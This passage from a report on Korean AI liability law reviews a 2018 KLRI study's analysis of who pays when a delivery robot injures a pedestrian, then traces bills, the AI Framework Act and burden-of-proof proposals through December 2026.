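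The liability chapter also omits the presumption of defect that the legislature added to the Act in 2017. The presumption was already in force when the study appeared, and Jang quotes the increased-damages clause from the same amendment. The presumption concerns the two things Jang thinks a victim cannot prove, the defect and its causal link to the damage.

It would not guarantee success. The pedestrian would first have to show that the robot was in normal use, although the courier company probably holds the records. They would then have to show that the cause lay within the manufacturer's practical control. That is plausible if the manufacturer manages the robot's learning remotely and approves each update, but much less so if the courier company trained the robot on its own routes. Finally, they would need evidence that such robots do not ordinarily hit people unless they are defective.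 The omission therefore makes product liability look less useful to victims than it was, but the Act would not necessarily work well for every learning system.

### Making the owner or operator pay

Jang is more open to two rules that can impose liability without fault. One is the liability of a structure's owner. Under this rule, the courier company could not avoid liability by proving due care, because it both owns and possesses the robot. Jang suggests that courts might apply the rule to AI by analogy in some cases, or that legislators could write a similar one for robots.

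The pedestrian would still have to prove a defect in the robot's installation or upkeep. In cases about structures, a court asks whether the precautions matched the danger. Sending a learning robot onto a crowded pavement without monitoring it might fail that test even if the manufacturer had sold a sound product. The rule would be harder to apply to a robot that hurt somebody despite suitable precautions.

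Oh considers operator liability the most suitable model for robots, because the victim need not prove a defect and the operator need not have been driving. Jang reports Oh's opinion but says only that the rule could apply by analogy in certain cases. The car accident compensation act covers only cars, so a court or the legislature would have to extend its rule to the delivery robot.

Under this model, the courier company would pay because it controls the robot's operation and benefits from it. The company cannot control each turn the robot makes, but it decides when and where to send it and can take it out of service. If that kind of control is enough, the analogy works despite the argument that users cannot control AI. The analogy is weaker for someone who uses a robot that another company runs remotely.

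### Two other grounds for liability

Hazard liability applies to activities such as nuclear power, which can cause harm however careful the operator is. Society allows these activities because they are useful, and whoever runs them for their own benefit pays if the danger leads to harm. In 1995 a committee of Korean civil law scholars proposed adding a general hazard liability rule to the Civil Act. The rule would have exempted the keeper of a dangerous facility or object only if the victim had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, or if the harm came from an event beyond anyone's control.

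Jang rejects hazard liability for AI because this kind of liability requires a special danger. The possible harm must be very large, as with a nuclear accident or a plane crash, or accidents must be very likely, as with cars. Jang does not think AI meets either condition. That is a reasonable view of a slow delivery robot, but the risk varies with how AI is used. By Jang's test, a self-driving car might qualify because it is a car, and so might an AI system that runs a dangerous chemical plant.

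Under benefit liability, the courier company should bear the harm from the robot's malfunctions because it chose the robot for its convenience or efficiency. Jang thinks a rule could rest on this reasoning, which does not require AI to be especially dangerous. The pedestrian would not have to identify a negligent person either.

The idea is undeveloped, however, and takes up only two sentences of the main text. Several parties benefit from the robot, including the manufacturer that sells it and the customer who receives the parcel. A workable rule would have to specify which of them is liable, whether a household with a cleaning robot owes as much as a large business, and what happens if a victim deliberately steps in front of the machine.

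### Two bills and the final advice

By 2018 two bills before the National Assembly dealt with some of these questions. Kang Hyo-sang introduced one of them, a framework bill on the "intelligent information society", in February 2017. Under Article 26, a user who suffered harm while using such technology could claim compensation from the service provider, or from the seller if the technology was part of a product. Liability would still depend on fault, but the burden of proof would be reversed, so the provider would have to prove that it had not acted intentionally or negligently. Other laws or a contract could displace this rule. The article would also invalidate contract terms that excluded or reduced liability for intent or gross negligence without good reason.

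A government committee could recommend insurance to developers and providers and help them pay for it, but could not require it. The article would also offer little help to the injured pedestrian, because its wording gives users the claim and the pedestrian was not using the robot.

Park Young-sun's robot framework bill followed in July 2017. It would make manufacturers liable for harm from defects in their robots. A victim who could not identify the manufacturer could claim against the commercial supplier. The bill counts software as a robot, so it might avoid the dispute over whether software is a product. It would also require the state to prepare policies on electronic personhood for sophisticated robots. Jang found the description of those robots unclear and noted that the bill did not specify how victims would be compensated if a manufacturer had a valid defence.

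Jang recommended caution on both bills because they overlapped with existing statutes and because Jang thought liability rules needed broader agreement first. Jang did support the first bill's plan for regular assessments of new technology and the laws that govern it.

The study concludes that Korea should amend its existing laws, base them on the limited AI then in use, and leave legal personhood for later. Amending individual statutes was also the most popular option in the survey, with 35.8% support. Jang suggested expanding the Framework Act on National Informatization, which governs the state's digital policy, and revising the statute that promotes intelligent robots.

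Jang wanted society to agree on whether to extend an existing strict-liability rule or create a new one. Jang called liability for malfunctions the most important and urgent issue, but did not choose whether the manufacturer, developer, owner or user should be liable. Self-driving cars were the one exception to this gradual approach. They were close to reaching the market, so Jang advised the government to consider a special act for them without waiting for a general solution.

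## Liability research and Korean law from 2019 to 2026

The 2018 study left the choice of a liability rule to later agreement. KLRI's researchers have published little on that choice since, while the government and the National Assembly have addressed parts of it. By December 2026, Korea had a rule for accidents involving self-driving cars and a general AI statute, but no special rule on who pays when other AI systems cause harm.

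### KLRI's work after 2018

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) has contributed to the liability debate mainly by hosting conferences, where outside scholars gave the main papers on the subject. According to KLRI, Jeong Sin-dong's paper at the October 2024 conference focused on recent legislative proposals in the European Union.

On 25 April 2025 KLRI held a conference on civil law and AI with the Korean Society of Property Law and a research institute at Korea University. In its notice of the event, KLRI (2025) lists five papers, of which two bear on liability:

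- Jang Won-Kyu, a co-author of KLRI's 2017 study of self-driving cars, discussed what the parties should consider when they sign a contract to develop an AI system. Such a contract can settle whether the developer or its client bears a loss, but it cannot take away the claim of an injured outsider.
- Shin Ji-hye, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, gave the paper on liability principles in the development and use of AI.

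In the discussion of Shin's paper, Jeong Won-jun, who by then led KLRI's AI Legislation Team, argued that it is difficult to check how an AI system reached a result because AI is unpredictable and hard to explain. Jeong added that without minimal legal rules at the development stage, a system may become even harder to control once people are using it. These remarks are the closest KLRI's staff have recently come to a position on AI liability. Jeong supported regulating developers before harm occurs, but did not settle whether the developer, the seller or the user should pay afterwards.

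Two recent KLRI reports on AI address subjects other than liability. *Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes in the AI Era* (2024) calls for rules on who may request the data that self-driving cars collect, and under what conditions. This data could help an injured person prove what a car did, but the report treats access to it as a matter of public law. *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI Development* (2025) examines when developers may use personal data to build AI systems.

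### Self-driving cars since 2020

The National Assembly amended the Compensation for Car Accidents Act in 2020. Under the amended Act, the operator of a self-driving car remains liable for deaths and injuries, and the operator's insurer pays the victim. If a defect in the car caused the accident, Article 29-2 allows the insurer to recover the money from whoever is legally liable, such as the manufacturer.

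Jo and Jang had proposed much the same arrangement in 2017, though the resemblance alone does not show that legislators relied on their study. The amendment also addresses how an insurer could prove a defect, which Jo and Jang had left open. It requires manufacturers to fit self-driving cars with a device that records driving data, and allows the transport ministry to set up a committee to investigate accidents using those records. Legislators did not adopt Lee Seung-jun's proposal to make the manufacturer directly liable to the victim.

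The amendment was designed for cars with a driver who can take over. According to Asia Business Daily's *Han Moon-cheol's Difficult AI Autonomous Vehicle Accidents... Insurance Industry Must Prepare*, published in early 2024, it is a rule for Level 3 vehicles, and liability legislation for Level 4 and above was still at an early stage.

### The 2020 roadmap

On 24 December 2020 the government put a plan for reforming AI law before a meeting on national policy. The version prepared for that meeting, the *Roadmap for Improving AI Laws, Systems and Regulations* (2020) (title translated from Korean), contains 30 tasks. A group of 40 academics and lawyers had helped to identify them. The government planned to start most of the tasks by 2022, but scheduled nearly all those on liability for 2023 or later:

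- **Damages.** The justice ministry and the Fair Trade Commission would review the Civil Act and the Product Liability Act.
- **Legal personhood.** The justice and science ministries would consider whether AI could itself owe compensation or face punishment.
- **Crime.** The science ministry would consider new administrative sanctions, such as reprogramming or destroying an AI system or suspending a service.
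- **Insurance.** The transport and maritime ministries would consider extending compulsory insurance and would review the rules for self-driving cars and ships.

The roadmap gives two reasons for the review of damages: victims find it hard to identify and prove what caused their loss, and it is unclear whether AI software counts as a product. An AI system's user may also escape liability by showing that they were not at fault, which leaves the victim to bear the loss.

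The ministries outlined two possible remedies. The first would impose a duty of care, including a duty of supervision, on those who operate AI systems or supply AI products and services. The second would create special conditions for liability. For example, designers and operators in high-risk fields closely tied to life and safety could be liable even if they were only slightly at fault or not at fault.

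This second option is narrower than the general hazard liability that Jang rejected in 2018. A rule limited to dangerous uses would largely avoid Jang's objection, but legislators would have to decide which uses to include.

The roadmap briefly describes both sides of the debate over legal personhood for AI. Supporters argue that personhood depends on a being's economic and social role, which AI could fill. Opponents regard AI as a tool that helps people. The government linked the question to the arrival of "strong" AI, meaning AI with human-level abilities, and decided to first clarify liability for AI as a tool.

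### The AI liability bill of 2023

A bill introduced in the National Assembly on 28 February 2023 would have settled part of the question sooner. Although the bill is named for liability, only one of its 34 articles, Article 22, sets a rule on compensation. According to the English text in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023), this article covers only "high-risk" AI, in fields such as transport, recruitment, lending and criminal investigation. The government would have specified the systems by decree.

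A business that developed or used such a system would have had to compensate its users for harm caused by a breach of its duties under the bill. Developers had to assess risks, keep records, provide for human supervision and strengthen cybersecurity. Businesses that offered products or services using the system had to monitor it and warn users of serious dangers. A business could escape or reduce its liability by proving any one of the following:

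- The AI system did not cause the damage.
- The business did not supply the product or service.
- It acted without intent or negligence.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science and technology at the time of supply.
- The defect resulted from complying with legal standards.

The third defence makes this fault liability with a reversed burden of proof, as in the "intelligent information society" bill of 2017. The user would still have had to prove a breach, and the article does not make clear who must prove causation. Its main sentence requires a breach that caused the damage, which the user would normally have to prove, but under the first defence it is the business that has to disprove a causal link with the AI system.

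Like the earlier bill, the 2023 bill allowed only users to bring a claim, so it would have excluded a pedestrian injured by someone else's delivery robot.

The bill was more helpful on evidence. A user could ask a business for data to check whether high-risk AI had put them at a disadvantage. If the business refused, the user could turn to a government committee, which could order the business to hand over the data within seven days.

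A separate mediation committee would have drafted a settlement within 60 days of an application, unless it extended the deadline. If both sides accepted the draft, it would have had the force of a court settlement. A party that did not reply within 15 days would have counted as refusing, so a private company could have blocked a settlement by staying silent. Insurance would have been voluntary, as under the 2017 bill.

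The bill never became law. The Assembly's term ended in May 2024, and under the Korean constitution pending bills lapse at the end of a term. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Liability Act*, still lists the bill as under deliberation.

### The AI Framework Act

The next Assembly passed a general AI statute, the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. An amendment promulgated two days earlier expanded the national AI committee, defined training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes.

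Much of the Act promotes the industry. Its strictest duties concern "high-impact AI". CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields, including medical devices, transport, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan assessments. Kim and colleagues explain that businesses must tell consumers when a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI, and that further duties apply to high-impact systems.

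The Act does not specify who must compensate a victim. The list of its articles published by KLRI (2026), which includes the January 2026 amendment, has no heading that mentions damages, compensation or insurance. The Act provides for criminal penalties and administrative fines, but victims do not receive that money. They must still claim under the Civil Act, the Product Liability Act or, after a road accident, the car accident compensation act.

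A business that breaches the new duties will not necessarily owe damages for the breach alone. Park Shin-uk considers a similar problem in *The Implications of Recent Artificial Intelligence Laws for Private Law* (2025). Under German law, anyone who breaks a statute meant to protect others is liable for the resulting harm. Korea's Civil Act has no such provision, so Park thinks a damages claim is very unlikely to arise in this way.

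A breach might still serve as evidence of negligence. Ko Yugang, a law professor at Seoul National University, expects breaches of the European Union's AI Act to be used this way (Asia Business Daily, *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation*, 2025). If Korean courts took the same approach to the AI Framework Act, a victim could use a breach to help prove fault under Article 750, but would still have to prove that the breach caused the damage. Lee Na-yeon reported in *AI Accidents Could Turn into Class Actions* (2026, title translated from Korean) that Korean lawyers were already advising companies to keep proof that they had met their legal duties, because AI accidents could lead to large damages suits.

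Civil society groups have criticised the Act for giving affected people inadequate rights and remedies. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025) lists this among the main controversies, along with weak penalties and a narrow definition of high-impact AI.

Members of the Assembly have since proposed many changes, but compensation has not been a prominent subject. In *From High-Risk AI Management to Looser Labelling* (title translated from Korean), An Se-jun (2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would require businesses to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risk of malfunctions when it connects to outside systems. Others concern national security, labelling, training data, workers and children. An does not describe any of the nine as creating a right to compensation.

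Until the law changes, lawyers and insurers have to apply older rules to AI. Hwang Hyun-ah of the Korea Insurance Research Institute told Asia Business Daily that insurers would probably be liable if an AI system sold policies unlawfully, because they are already liable when their employees do so. Jang rejected the comparison between AI and employees in 2018, but it is more plausible in insurance, where customers already seek compensation from the company when a sale goes wrong.

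### Proposals to make proof easier

The most developed proposals in Korea now concern the burden of proof. At an international congress of civil lawyers in Seoul in June 2025, Ko described three obstacles for victims: AI systems produce results by an opaque process, learn without direct human commands, and connect to many other systems. It is hard to find out why a financial-advice algorithm made a wrong decision, as Asia Business Daily reported, so someone with a good claim may receive nothing.

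Scholars at the congress proposed that, under certain conditions, the law should presume that a business was negligent or that its negligence caused the damage, unless the business proves otherwise. They also proposed letting courts or officials order businesses to disclose technical information. They wanted fair standards for when a business escapes liability and for how several liable parties share the final cost.

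Such a presumption would go beyond the one Korea added to the Product Liability Act in 2017. It could cover claims based on fault, and it could apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as to a manufacturer. As with the 2017 presumption, how much it helped victims would depend on the facts they had to prove first.

Bills to change the Product Liability Act also focus on proof. Kim and colleagues counted eight in the Assembly that began its term in 2024, none of which had reached a plenary vote when they wrote in 2025. The bills they use as examples would do one of three things:

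- lower the burden of proof in car accidents that require expertise in complex machinery;
- make the manufacturer prove that a defect did not cause the damage;
- strengthen courts' power to order the production of documents.

Kim and colleagues expected industry to strongly oppose reform, but on 1 December 2026 a subcommittee of the Assembly's National Policy Committee approved an amendment known as "Dohyeon's Law" (Edaily, 2026, *Burden of Proof to Fall for Sudden-Acceleration Victims*, title translated from Korean). The amendment would ease the burden of proof for victims of accidents in which a car is suspected of accelerating by itself. The full committee and the plenary Assembly must still approve it.

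The amendment could help victims when faulty software makes a car accelerate, because a car is clearly a product. Someone harmed by an AI program sold without hardware would first have to persuade a court that the program is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes this obstacle by counting software as a product. Park concludes that Korean and European product liability law are therefore no longer easy to compare, and that Korea should consider the differences when it designs a liability system for AI.

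### How Korean law compares with the 2018 advice

Jang made seven recommendations in the 2018 study and also concluded that the Product Liability Act needed changes before it could cover AI properly. Korean law now reflects some of this advice, but the main questions about liability remain open.

| Advice in 2018 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support AI while keeping it under human control and setting standards for its use | Followed in outline. The AI Framework Act combines support for industry with safety and transparency duties |
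| Base the law on current, limited AI and leave legal personhood for later | Followed. AI has no legal personhood |
| Amend existing statutes rather than pass a new framework act | Followed at first, then not. Legislators overhauled the informatization act and amended the robot act in 2020, but passed a separate AI Framework Act in 2024 |
| Seek agreement on extending a strict-liability rule or creating a new one | Undecided |
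| Consider a special act for self-driving cars | Partly followed. A 2019 act promotes their commercial use, but the liability rules are in the existing compensation act |
| Change the Product Liability Act to suit AI | Undecided. The pending amendment concerns proof in suspected sudden-acceleration cases |
| Balance the use and protection of personal data | Followed. Amendments in force since August 2020 allow wider use of pseudonymised data |
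| Make full use of ethical guidelines, because legislation takes time | Followed. The government issued national AI ethics standards in December 2020 |
| Regularly assess the technology's effects and use the results to improve the law | Partly followed. The AI Framework Act provides for impact assessments of high-impact AI |

These matches do not show that KLRI caused the changes. The clearest sign of its influence is in the 2020 roadmap, which cites Jang's survey of experts as evidence that AI's personhood and responsibility ranked first among important legal issues. That ranking counts only respondents' first choices. Officials therefore knew of the survey but still postponed their review of damages until at least 2023.
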